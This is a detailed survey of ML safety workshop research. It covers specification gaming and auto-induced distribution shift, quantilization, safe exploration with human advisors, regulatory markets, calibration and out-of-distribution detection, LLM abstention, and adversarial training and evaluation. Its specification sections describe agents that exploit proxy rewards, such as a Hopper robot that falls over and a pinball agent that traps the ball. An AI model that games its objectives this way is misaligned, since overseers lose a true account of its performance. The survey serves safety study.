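| Adversarial examples | 14 | 40% |
| Interpretability | 5 | 14% |
| Safe RL | 3 | 9% |
| Other robustness | 3 | 9% |
| Fairness | 2 | 6% |
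| Verification | 2 | 6% |
| Privacy | 1 | 3% |

Adversarial examples took up 40% of the workshop, by far the largest share of any subject, although the call did not name them. They fit best under worst-case robustness, one of its eleven topics. Most of this imbalance was already present in the submissions. Half of the near-term submissions were on adversarial examples, and reviewers barely changed that share, accepting 30 near-term papers of which 14 (47%) were on the subject.

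The call for papers gave the three areas roughly equal space, but most of the accepted papers were on robustness. About 24 were on robustness, six on assurance and four on specification, if adversarial examples, verification and safe RL all count as robustness and the five long-term papers are sorted by content. One other paper, on regulation, fits none of the three areas. No title in the workshop's list of *accepted papers* mentions interruptibility.

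Some researchers already worked on both near-term and long-term safety. Hadfield-Menell also co-wrote a paper on adversarial training. Dan Hendrycks, one of the UDL organisers, had a paper on using pre-training to improve robustness and uncertainty estimates.

The line between near-term and long-term work was also less clear than the count suggests. Krakovna did not say what made a paper long-term. Two of the five long-term papers were about agents that must avoid fatal mistakes, and could easily have been classed as safe RL. Moving them would have left three long-term papers out of 35, or 9%.

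### Objectives that go wrong

*Key Concepts in AI Safety Specification in Machine Learning*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), distinguishes between the task a designer wants done, the proxy objective the designer gives the system, and what the system actually does. A specification can fail at more than one point between the intended task and the system's behavior, and two of the long-term papers examined different points.

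In *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues studied systems that alter the data they will later receive. Krakovna gives the example of a household robot that has to predict whether its owner will want coffee. The robot could learn the owner's habits, or it could wake the owner early, which makes the answer easier to predict. Distribution shift usually has an outside cause, but here the system causes it and becomes more accurate as a result.

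A longer version by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, includes a test that is small enough to work through by hand. An agent plays a game against its own previous move. In each round it either cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on both moves:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
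| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always earns the agent half a point more in the current round but lowers its reward in the next round by a whole point. An agent that has just defected gets −5 in total if it keeps defecting for ten rounds. If it switches to cooperating, it gets −1 in the first round and 0 after that.

The researchers set the agent to maximise only its current reward, so they wanted it to defect, even though defecting earns less in total. Cooperating is like waking the owner early, because the agent accepts a lower reward now to make later rounds easier. An agent that ignores the future has no incentive to do that.

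Ordinary learning algorithms almost always defected, as intended. The researchers then added population-based training, in which many agents learn in parallel and the method regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, while randomly varying how fast the agents learn. With large populations, the agents often ended up cooperating, although the rewards had not changed. This happened because the method compares agents by their latest reward, and a habitual cooperator is getting 0 while a habitual defector is getting −½, so the method copies the cooperator. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each move, sometimes failed even without a population, cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs.

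As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues moved the agents between copies of the game, so that each agent's cooperation benefited whichever agent arrived next. This "context swapping" reduced cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary algorithms, although cooperation still reached as much as 20% in small populations with very frequent selection.

They also simulated a news site, where showing people an article makes them more interested in its topic and drives away users who dislike it. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests and the mix of users faster. Usually only one type of user was left after a few hundred steps. The simulation shows that changing the training method can strengthen these effects even when the objective stays the same. It isn't evidence about how real readers behave, because the researchers built the effects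 into it. Context swapping did not work well in this simulation.

A designer who inspected only the objective would have missed all of this, so the paper gives a reason to treat the choice of learning algorithm as part of the specification. It also treats distribution shift, which the call had listed under robustness, as partly a problem of incentives.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) was about reward hacking, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues later described in *Specification gaming* (2020). It tested quantilization, a method that Taylor had proposed in 2016. A quantilizer ranks human demonstrations by the proxy reward, then imitates a random one from the top of the ranking, say the best 10%. It should do better than an average demonstration without straying far from what people do.

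Suppose that one demonstration in a hundred uses a trick that gets the highest proxy score but does 100 points of hidden damage, which the proxy doesn't measure. A system that imitates people will use the trick 1% of the time and do 1 point of hidden damage on average. A system that maximises the proxy will use it every time and do 100. A quantilizer that picks at random from the top 10% of demonstrations by proxy score will use it a tenth of the time and do 10 on average. If a quantilizer keeps a fraction *q* of the demonstrations, it chooses any action at most 1/*q* times as often as the demonstrators did. If their average hidden damage is *k*, the quantilizer's is therefore at most *k*/*q*.

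This guarantee holds if the proxy can only overestimate the agent's performance. If the proxy can also underestimate performance, but only up to a known limit, a weaker guarantee holds. Carey proved that the quantilizer has no guarantee if the underestimate has no limit.

Carey tried the method on three simulated tasks with deliberately poor proxies:

- In Mountain Car, the agent should drive out of a valley quickly, but its reward was for being far to the right. The agent trained to maximise the proxy stayed on the right-hand hill and did not go to the finish.
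- In Hopper, a one-legged robot should travel forward without falling, but its reward was for leaning forward. The maximising agent leaned forward and fell over.
- In Video Pinball, the proxy was the game score, and the true reward subtracted a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers, where it scores indefinitely.

Quantilizers beat the proxy-maximising agent in all three tasks. One that kept only the top 1% of demonstrations was also clearly better than plain imitation in Hopper, but quantilizers were somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks. Krakovna summarised them as beating both alternatives in every task, and Carey's abstract also overstates the results. Pinball was the only task where the theory offered a guarantee, but the method did not work best there. The theory assumes an exact quantilizer, whereas Carey's was a neural network trained on a few hundred games.

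### Mistakes that an agent cannot undo

Vanessa Kosoy studied how an agent can learn in a world where a single mistake can be irreversible. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced the work two weeks before the workshop in *New paper* (2019), which described Kosoy as a MIRI research associate. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) measured success by regret, the difference between the agent's expected reward and that of the best possible policy. If regret grows more slowly than the length of the task, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero, and the agent can fairly be said to have learned.

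Kosoy gives an example of why this can be impossible. An agent has two buttons, A and B. In one possible world, each press of A gives 1 point, and pressing B permanently ends all rewards. In the other world, the buttons are swapped. The agent doesn't know which world it is in and can find out only by pressing a button. An agent that presses A first loses everything in the second world. One that tosses a coin has an even chance of losing everything in either world, so its expected regret is about 500 over 1,000 rounds and about 1,000 over 2,000 rounds. Whatever algorithm the agent uses, regret grows in proportion to the length of the task.

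Most earlier theory avoided the difficulty by assuming that no such traps exist or by dividing time into episodes. The episodic work either reset the world after each episode or ignored the harm from a trap once the episode was over. Kosoy pointed out that algorithms with episodic guarantees eventually fall into every trap they encounter, which is unacceptable for a surgical robot or a spacecraft that nobody can simulate well enough.

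Kosoy's solution was to let the agent hand a decision to an advisor, usually a person. In the two-button example, the agent needs to delegate only once. If the advisor presses A, the agent can rule out the world in which A is fatal, because it knows the advisor never triggers a trap. It then presses A from then on with no regret.

The full algorithm does the same with a longer list of possible worlds. It picks one according to how probable each seems and follows the best plan for it. It drops worlds whose probability has become very small. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action in every world still on the list, and delegates to the advisor if not.

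Kosoy proved that regret then grows at most as the ¾ power of the task's length, and the number of delegations roughly as the ¼ power. If the task becomes 10,000 times longer, the limit on regret rises a thousandfold and the number of requests for help only about tenfold.

The advisor must avoid traps and have at least a small chance of choosing the best action, but it need not be an expert. In a world without traps, an advisor that chose at random would qualify. Always avoiding traps is still a demanding requirement for a human surgeon. The proof also requires a finite list of possible worlds that includes the real one, and finite numbers of states and actions. It has little bearing on a neural network that must interpret camera images.

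In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) used neural networks and gave no proofs. They also made the opposite assumption about simulation. Their agents could die as often as necessary in a simulator, but then had only one attempt at each new environment. They asked whether an agent that had learned about a danger would avoid it somewhere unfamiliar.

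The first environments were five-by-five grids, each with one lava square and one goal. The agent got 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 1 for entering the lava, and each attempt ended after at most 50 steps. In the harder version, the agent saw only the squares around it and had to uncover the rest of the map. Running out of time counted as an acceptable failure, and touching lava as a catastrophe. A standard deep Q-network, which uses a neural network to estimate the value of each move, still entered lava on new grids after training on 1,000 others.

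Two simple additions each reduced catastrophes, even with few training grids. One was to train nine networks separately and average their estimates, so that a single network's overestimate of a fatal move did not determine the agent's choice. The other was a "blocker", a second network trained to recognise fatal moves, which vetoed any move it rated more than 50% likely to be fatal. With more than 100 training grids, however, agents with the blocker solved fewer new grids than the plain network did, possibly because the blocker vetoed too many harmless moves.

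Krakovna's summary covers only the grids. Kenton and colleagues also tried a simplified version of CoinRun, a game in which the agent runs and jumps over lava to reach a coin. They trained five agents on between 10 and 200 levels, and combining the agents did not significantly reduce catastrophes. A mistake in the grids kills the agent one step later, whereas in CoinRun the agent may be in the air for about five steps, unable to save itself, before it lands in the lava. OATML (2019), the Oxford group behind the paper, suspected that combining agents also made the behaviour less coherent from one step to the next, which matters in a game with momentum.

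When the five agents had trained on ten levels, disagreement among them also helped to predict whether the agent was one step from disaster, so the system could call for a person. It helped less for predictions ten steps ahead, or after training on more levels. A warning one step before the lava may come too late for a person to stop the agent.

The panellists had worried that solutions for today's systems might not work for much more capable ones. In these experiments, a solution failed to carry over from a small grid to a simple platform game, just as context swapping had failed to carry over from a two-move game to simulated news readers. All the environments were toys, so we can't draw precise conclusions about advanced AI from the failures. But they make the warning seem reasonable, because each method failed after a much smaller change of setting.

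### A market for regulators

The last long-term paper, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020, a version revised after the workshop), had no experiments. Clark and Hadfield worried that governments are too slow and have too few engineers to regulate AI, while companies that regulate themselves have a conflict of interest. They proposed putting private regulators between the two. A government would decide on the result it wanted, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license several private firms to achieve it. Every car company would have to buy regulation from one of these firms, but could choose which.

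The private regulators would compete on cost and convenience but were not supposed to compete on safety, because a regulator that missed the government's target would risk losing its licence. Clark and Hadfield hoped the chance to profit would lead engineers to invent better ways of checking AI systems, perhaps including safety teams who left AI companies to start their own regulators.

Clark and Hadfield took seriously the danger that a regulator would go easy on its customers to please them. They described how credit rating agencies, paid by the companies whose bonds they rated, gave top ratings to securities that collapsed in 2008. They also blamed the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 partly on the US aviation regulator, which had left much of the checking to Boeing. They gave a more hopeful example, a scheme in which approved private auditors inspect makers of medical devices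 on behalf of five countries. The scheme grew from 222 participating manufacturers in January 2017 to 2,711 in August 2018, but Clark and Hadfield thought it was too early to say whether it worked.

They also admitted that the market could fail if only two or three companies made a particular kind of AI, because there would be too few customers to keep several regulators in business. This is a serious weakness for long-term safety, because the most advanced systems are also likely to be the most expensive, and few companies may be able to build them.

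Clark and Hadfield's detailed example was a present-day problem, adversarial attacks on the image recognition in commercial drones. The government would set a limit on how often attacks may succeed. Private regulators would test drones against secret collections of attacks, and would try to win customers by making adversarial training cheaper. The paper fitted none of the call's three areas, but its example shared a subject with 14 of the workshop's near-term papers. It also dealt with who would make a drone company use the defences, which those papers could leave aside.

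*Regulatory Markets* (2023) restated the proposal and added the argument that private regulators would learn from everyday practice and so be less likely to concentrate on a few politically prominent risks.

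## What did the workshops count as a model that knows when it may be wrong?

At SafeML, Kenton and colleagues used disagreement among networks as a sign that an agent should ask for human help. UDL first met five weeks later, and such warnings were half of its subject. In the 2019 call on ICML's site, the organisers described well-calibrated uncertainty as "indispensable" for self-driving cars and medical diagnosis. They asked for networks that detect OOD inputs and for ways to calibrate confidence. In the 2020 call, ICML's *Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning Workshop (UDL)*, the organisers added that confidence should be reliable "in typical and unforeseen scenarios".

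To count as knowing when it may be wrong, a model had to be well calibrated and also less confident about out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. UDL's standing example of a failure was a digit classifier that is sure about a picture of a cat. Such a classifier is too confident about OOD inputs, but it may well pass a calibration test, since people normally run that test on digits.

### How a digit classifier can be sure about a cat

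The classifier's last step is to compute ten scores, one for each digit. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities. It raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides each result by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Suppose the curve of the cat's back resembles part of a 3, so that 3 gets a score of 8 and the other nine digits get 2 each. The probability of a 3 is then *e*⁸/(*e*⁸ + 9*e*²), or about 98%. The ten probabilities have to add up to 1, so the network cannot output "none of these". The probabilities depend only on the differences between the scores, so if all ten scores were lower by 10 because the picture hardly resembles any digit, the probability of a 3 would still be about 98%.

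More training on digits won't necessarily help. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that has learned to tell cats from dogs. It may confidently label an airplane a cat or a dog if the airplane has some feature that separates the two. Its training didn't require it to learn what separates both animals from airplanes.

### Two ways to keep score

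The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). A researcher sorts predictions into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{confidence}_b - \text{accuracy}_b\bigr|$$

Here *n* is the number of predictions and *n*_b the number in bin *b*. If a model makes 60 predictions at 0.9 confidence and 45 are right, its accuracy in that bin is 0.75 and the gap is 0.15. If its other 40 predictions are at 0.6 confidence and 24 are right, its accuracy in that bin is 0.6 and there is no gap. The bins hold 0.6 and 0.4 of the predictions, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

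The result can depend on the choice of bins, as ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ConfidenceBench*. If 30 of the 40 less confident predictions were right instead of 24, the model would be overconfident by 0.15 in one bin and underconfident by 0.15 in the other, so the ECE would be 0.15. If all 100 predictions were in one bin, the two errors would nearly cancel out and the ECE would be 0.03.

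A model can have a perfect ECE and still not be very useful. In the original example 69 of the 100 predictions are right, so a model that reported 0.69 every time would have an ECE of zero, but its confidence would not help anyone pick out the doubtful cases. The Brier score partly corrects for this. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. The model that always reports 0.69 scores 0.214. One that reports 0.75 for the first sixty predictions and 0.6 for the rest also has an ECE of zero, but its Brier score is slightly better, at 0.209.

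Overconfidence on familiar inputs is fairly easy to fix. Temperature scaling divides all the scores by one number before the softmax step. Dividing them by 3 would lower the network's confidence that the cat is the digit 3 from 98% to 45%, without changing which digit it chooses for any picture. Engineers pick the number that gives the best calibration on held-out data, so if that data consists of digits, the number may be wrong for cats.

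The usual measure for OOD detection is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). A detector gives each input a score and classifies it as familiar if the score is above some threshold. AUROC covers all thresholds, and it equals the chance that a random familiar input scores higher than a random unfamiliar one. For example, if three familiar inputs score 0.95, 0.8 and 0.6, and two unfamiliar ones score 0.9 and 0.5, there are six pairs to compare. The 0.95 exceeds both unfamiliar scores, while the 0.8 and the 0.6 exceed only the 0.5. The familiar input scores higher in four of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.67. A perfect detector gets 1 and random guessing gets 0.5.

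A good AUROC doesn't imply good calibration. Halving every score would leave the AUROC unchanged, because the order stays the same, but each score would then express half the confidence. In practice, someone also has to choose a threshold, and one low enough to accept all three familiar inputs would also accept the unfamiliar input that scored 0.9.

### Four ways to estimate doubt

**Bayesian neural networks.** An ordinary network has one set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A Bayesian network keeps many possible sets. The researcher first chooses a prior, which gives each set of weights a probability before any data comes in. Bayes' rule then raises the probability of the sets that fit the training examples:

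$$p(w \mid D) \propto p(D \mid w)\,p(w)$$

Here *w* is a set of weights and *D* is the training data. To classify a new picture, the method averages the predictions from every set of weights, weighted by each set's probability given *D*. If the prior and the model are right, the averages are the correct probabilities given the data. But it is hard to know whether a prior over millions of weights is right. The exact average is also infeasible to compute for ordinary networks, so researchers approximate it.

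In a **deep ensemble**, the researcher trains several networks, say five, from different random starting points and averages their predictions. Li and colleagues treat this as a fairly accurate approximation to the Bayesian average. Five networks need five times as much computation as one, and the method comes with no guarantee. It also relies on networks that make the same predictions for digits making different predictions for a cat, but they may all have learned to detect the same curve.

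Both methods can separate two kinds of uncertainty. If two networks each give a smudged digit a 50% chance of being a 1 and a 50% chance of being a 7, their matching predictions indicate that the image is ambiguous (aleatoric uncertainty). If one network gives a picture of a cat a 100% chance of being a 1 and the other gives it a 100% chance of being a 7, their different predictions indicate epistemic uncertainty, the only kind that more training data can reduce. The average prediction is the same in both cases, so a detector that uses only the average can't distinguish the smudged digit from the cat.

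**Distance-aware single models.** A single network can also measure how far an input is from its training data. The Mahalanobis method takes the numbers that the network's second-to-last layer produces for each training image and averages them by class. It then measures how far a new image's numbers are from the nearest average, allowing for how widely the training images spread in each direction. ICML's *Poster Session* for UDL in 2020 lists a paper on "distance awareness" by Jeremiah Liu and colleagues, including the UDL organiser Balaji Lakshminarayanan. These methods need little computation, but they rely on the network's inner layers to separate unfamiliar inputs from training data, and a network trained only to sort digits may not separate cats from digits.

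**Conformal prediction sets.** A conformal method returns a set of possible labels instead of one label with a probability. For the set to contain the correct label 90% of the time, an engineer might set aside 99 labelled digits. For each digit, the engineer calculates 1 minus the network's probability for the correct label, then uses the 90th smallest result as a cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.7, the set for a new picture includes every label with a probability of at least 0.3. A clearly written 7 gives a set with one label, while a careless one might give both 1 and 7.

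Only this last method has a guarantee that holds however bad the network is. The set contains the right label at least 90% of the time, on average, provided that the new pictures come from the same source as the 99. Because this is an average, the sets could contain the right label for 99% of 1s and only 70% of 8s. The guarantee also doesn't cover the cat, which comes from a different source. Given the network's 98% probability that the cat is a 3, the method would return a set containing only 3, with no warning. Titles from 2021, such as "PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift", suggest that some UDL researchers tried to loosen the same-source condition.

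### What UDL's own papers found

Several of these ideas came from UDL's organisers. Dan Hendrycks, with Kevin Gimpel, had proposed the highest softmax probability as a simple test for OOD inputs. Yixuan Li was an author of ODIN, which refines that test by slightly altering the input and using temperature scaling. Lakshminarayanan was the first author of the paper on deep ensembles. The organisers had therefore helped to start the literature on calibration and OOD detection to which they invited contributions. All six contributed talks in 2021 were on Bayesian methods or OOD detection, according to ICML's programme, and at least one argued against a common assumption about both.

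In the talk *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?*, Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021) asked whether exact Bayesian reasoning would flag unfamiliar inputs. Many researchers assumed it would, and blamed disappointing results on the approximations used in its place. Henning and colleagues avoided these approximations by studying infinitely wide networks. With a suitable prior, such a network is equivalent to a Gaussian process, an older statistical model for which the Bayesian calculation is exact.

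The researchers used data simple enough to plot. One set had 20 training points in two clusters on a plane, and the other had 50 points in two rings, one inside the other. A good detector should have low uncertainty near the points and high uncertainty elsewhere, including in the empty centre of the rings. A Gaussian process with a standard distance-based formula did this. The version equivalent to an infinite neural network with ReLU units, a common choice, had too little uncertainty in the centre and in the gap between the rings. Finite networks, which the researchers approximated with a slow but accurate sampling method, behaved much like the infinite ones.

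They also gave a thought experiment in which only two rules could have produced the data, and the rules give different answers for every input. A few examples are enough to show which rule is correct. After that, a perfect Bayesian has no doubt about any input, however strange. Bayesian doubt is about which rule is right, and examples can settle that even if none of them resembles the new input.

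The thought experiment is more convincing than the plots, because points on a plane are very different from photographs, as Henning and colleagues acknowledged. A longer version, *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (D'Angelo and Henning, 2021), added that a model that detects out-of-distribution inputs well may generalise less well. This makes sense, because a model generalises by making confident predictions on inputs it hasn't seen.

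In *No True State-of-the-Art?*, Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) compared detectors on real images. They noted that researchers typically claimed their new methods beat older ones on datasets they had chosen themselves. They trained the same type of network on three sets of small images, two of everyday objects and animals and one of house numbers, and tested it on seven sets, including celebrity faces and indoor scenes. They left out pairs of training and test sets with too many classes in common, which left 16 pairs. On these they compared the softmax test, ODIN, the Mahalanobis method and their own method, POD, which measures the average distance to 20 stored images from each class. None of the methods was given unfamiliar images in advance.

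| Comparison by AUROC | Wins out of 16, all training data | Wins out of 16, a tenth of the data |
|---|---|---|
| ODIN over softmax | 14 | 13 |
| Mahalanobis over softmax | 14 | 7 |
| Mahalanobis over ODIN | 12 | 3 |
| POD over Mahalanobis | 4 | 10 |

No method performed best in every comparison, and the ranking changed with the amount of training data. Tajwar and colleagues attributed the Mahalanobis method's decline with less data to its need to estimate how the data spreads in every direction, which takes many examples. Even with the settings of ODIN and Mahalanobis tuned on unfamiliar images, Mahalanobis won 11 of the 16 comparisons with all the training data but 6 with a tenth of it.

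Tajwar and colleagues built two toy datasets to show that better engineering could not remove the inconsistency. In one, the unfamiliar points were far from all the training data and from the boundary between the two classes. The softmax test gave every unfamiliar point higher confidence than any familiar one, so its AUROC was 0, while a distance-based method scored a perfect 1. In the other, the unfamiliar points were close to the boundary and to a few stray training points. The softmax test scored 1 and the distance-based method 0.325. They concluded that OOD detection was too broad a problem to have a best method.

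Their paper also cites a third UDL paper from 2021, on a "simple fix" for the Mahalanobis method. Lakshminarayanan and his co-authors had found that the plain softmax test beats Mahalanobis when the familiar and unfamiliar images are very similar. Those cases probably matter most to a hospital, which is more likely to see an image of an unknown disease than one unrelated to medicine.

Li and colleagues, including Andrew Wilson, an organiser of the 2018 UAI workshop on uncertainty, took the criticism further in 2025. They argued that neither the softmax test nor distance methods measure whether an input comes from somewhere new. The softmax test measures how unsure the network is about which known label to use, and distance methods measure how unusual the network's internal values are. They tested 14 image models with thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images. Methods based on the networks'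 output scores also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar images on average. When they trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and showed it dogs, the Mahalanobis method got an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

They also found that Bayesian uncertainty estimates became less useful for detection as training data increased, which is what the thought experiment predicts. Bayesian methods can still help when data is scarce. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, Raina and Schmah (2025) found that Bayesian scores beat their non-Bayesian counterparts with 5,000 training images or fewer.

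### Harms that a confidence score can and cannot catch

A good confidence score can prevent harm if a person or system acts on it. Tajwar and colleagues gave the example of a network trained on certain diseases, which should ideally refer a patient with a different disease to an expert. Similarly, a car could slow down when its vision system has low confidence about what is in the road.

These measures don't test whether the model was given the right task. A news site could use a perfectly calibrated model to rank articles by how likely each reader is to click on them. If the top articles left readers angry or misinformed, the scores would not show it, because the predictions about clicks would still be right. Five more networks would make similar predictions, and a conformal set would contain the right answer as often as promised. The SafeML organisers would have called this a specification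 failure. UDL's organisers did not ask for work on objectives in any of their three calls, although the 2021 posters included "Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning".

A calibrated model can also be unfair to some groups of people. If a diagnostic model reports 80% confidence for everyone but is right for 90% of men and 70% of women, it will look well calibrated on a test set with equal numbers of each. ECE also counts all mistakes equally, whether the model has missed a rash or a tumour. Someone still has to decide how confident the model must be before its predictions are used, and that depends on how much harm an error would do.

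### Language models that can decline to answer

A language model's output is rarely limited to a fixed list of labels. The model can state its confidence in words or decline to answer, and most of the recent research on whether models can detect their own likely errors is about these two abilities.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, showed that a well-calibrated model can still make things up. A model trained only to predict the next word tends to give well-calibrated probabilities to pieces of text. Kalai and colleagues proved that such a model must sometimes produce false statements, even if its training text contains no errors. If a fifth of the birthdays in that text appear only once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. It can't work out an unfamiliar birthday from a pattern,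 so it spreads its probability over many dates and produces one of them. A model that admitted ignorance instead would be more trustworthy, though less well calibrated in this sense.

They attributed much of the problem's persistence to tests that count only right answers, since a guess can't lower the score. They proposed telling the model the penalty for a wrong answer. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *L* and abstaining earns 0, then answering raises the expected score when the probability *p* of being right satisfies *p* − *L*(1 − *p*) > 0, or *p* > *L*/(1 + *L*). With a penalty of 3, the model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure.

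Kalai and colleagues tried this on 4,326 factual questions with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. All four abstained more as the stated penalty for wrong answers rose, but with penalties of 3 and 9, each would still have scored higher by never answering. The researchers then had each model answer twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed, a method similar to a deep ensemble that takes less compute. This lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on the ordinary test from 71% to 61%, but raised its score from 0.46 to 0.55 when the stated penalty was 1.

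A model that abstains often may only be reacting to the wording of the prompt. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (weights). Adding an instruction to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91% on average. With that instruction, raising the required confidence from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one percentage point. Moon also tried recalibrating each model's estimate of whether its answer was correct and applying the threshold outside the model. This did better than the instruction at a 50% threshold when the calibration data came from the test questions themselves, but worse at a 75% threshold when the data came from a different set of questions. The conformal guarantee also depends on calibration data from the right source.

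Models' statements about their own confidence have also had a poor reputation. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) is too pessimistic about the best models when it argues that a language model has learned how people express confidence, but not how often they are right when they do. ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions and asked for a probability with each answer. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both had Brier scores of 0.103. One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, got 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and always reporting 25%. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was by far the worst at 0.367, although it was one of the newer models.

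Models that reason before answering also tend to abstain more on questions they are likely to get wrong. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) tested four such models on four datasets. In all 16 combinations, the model abstained more often on questions it had previously got wrong than on those it had got right.

The best models have improved quickly on tests that penalise guessing. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a set of hard factual questions on which a wrong answer lowers the score and an abstention does not. A score of 100 means every answer was right, and 0 means as many wrong answers as right ones. When the test launched in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025), the company behind it, reported that even the best models scored only slightly above 0. On the current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable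 5.2 scores 67, even though Artificial Analysis has removed the questions that had become too easy.

Fable 5.2 gets 79% of the questions right. If its score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, it gets about 12% wrong, which is more than half of the questions it fails to answer correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon is far more cautious and gives a wrong answer to only 4% of the questions it doesn't get right. But LFM3-1.7B, which appears from its name to be a very small model, is also among the best on that measure, at 8%, and a model that refused every question would get a perfect 0%.

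## What did the workshops count as a robust model?

UDL covered robustness as well as uncertainty. When a model signals that it may be wrong, someone else still has to deal with the doubtful cases, and a robust model would leave fewer of them. In the 2021 call on ICML's site, the organisers asked for learning algorithms that cope better with "temporal, geographical, hardware, adversarial shifts", grouping adversarial attacks with other kinds of distribution shift.

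An attacker chooses a change in order to fool the model, whereas a natural shift, such as a hospital's switch to a new scanner, has no such aim. Researchers therefore measure robustness to natural shifts by average accuracy on the new images. They measure worst-case robustness by whether the model is still correct after the most damaging change the attacker could make to each image. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

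### Training against an attacker

Many defences against adversarial examples are forms of adversarial training, which means training a network on images altered to fool it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote its aim as a single formula:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\right]$$

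Here *x* is an image, *y* is its correct label, and 𝒟 is the distribution they are drawn from. The network's weights are *θ*, and *δ* is the change the attacker adds to the image, chosen from the allowed set *S*. The loss *L* is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability.

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. The attacker picks the allowed change that raises the loss most (max), 𝔼 averages the resulting loss over all images, and training adjusts the weights to minimize that average (min). In practice, training alternates between altering a batch of images so that the current network misclassifies them and updating the network to predict their correct labels.

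*S* is usually a norm ball, the set of all changes up to some small size ε. Researchers most often limit the change to each pixel value separately (the ℓ∞ norm). A common test uses CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with a limit of 8/255. This is 8 steps on the colour scale of 0 to 255, so a red value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. The ℓ2 norm instead limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so the attacker can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little.

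If the highest possible loss for an image is low enough, no allowed change to the image can fool the network, but nobody can compute this maximum exactly for large networks. Mądry and colleagues approximated it with a search that repeatedly makes small changes to the image that raise the loss. They ran the search from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images and reached similar losses each time, which suggested that much worse changes were hard to find. Under the strongest attacks they tried, their networks classified 89% of handwritten digits and 46% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. They concluded that secure neural networks were "within reach".

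### Why defences looked stronger than they were

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly under every allowed change. An attack can miss harmful changes, so the measured accuracy is an upper limit on the true one, and a weak attack makes any defence look good. Researchers usually tested their own defences and had to choose the attack settings themselves.

Some defences also made errors harder for attacks to find without removing them. Most attacks follow the gradient, the slope of the loss, so they can fail when a defence flattens it. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives a simple example. Multiplying all of a network's output scores by a large number never changes which label it picks, but it can push the network's confidence so close to 100% that the computer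 rounds the slope to zero.

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) reported that three papers had shown 18 proposed defences to be weaker than first reported. It described one warning sign, a defence that appears to do better against a more powerful attacker. The stronger attacker could always copy the weaker one, so such a result means the test went wrong.

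Croce and Hein presented AutoAttack, a robustness test, as a poster at UDL in 2020. It combines four attacks, one of which doesn't use gradients, and leaves the tester no settings to choose. A model counts as robust on an image only if it withstands all four. They ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components. Robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported for all but one model, where the two figures differed by 0.03 percentage points. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight.

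AutoAttack also changed the ranking of defences. At the usual perturbation limit on CIFAR-10, it lowered the two highest reported accuracies under attack from 68.7% and 66.9% to 36.5% and 26.9%. The 2017 model by Mądry and colleagues fell only from 47.0% to 44.0%, so it was more robust than both. A defence for handwritten digits fell from 64% to zero. The models that held up best used variants of adversarial training, some with extra training data. Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as a minimal test for any new defence and did not claim that it was the strongest possible attack.

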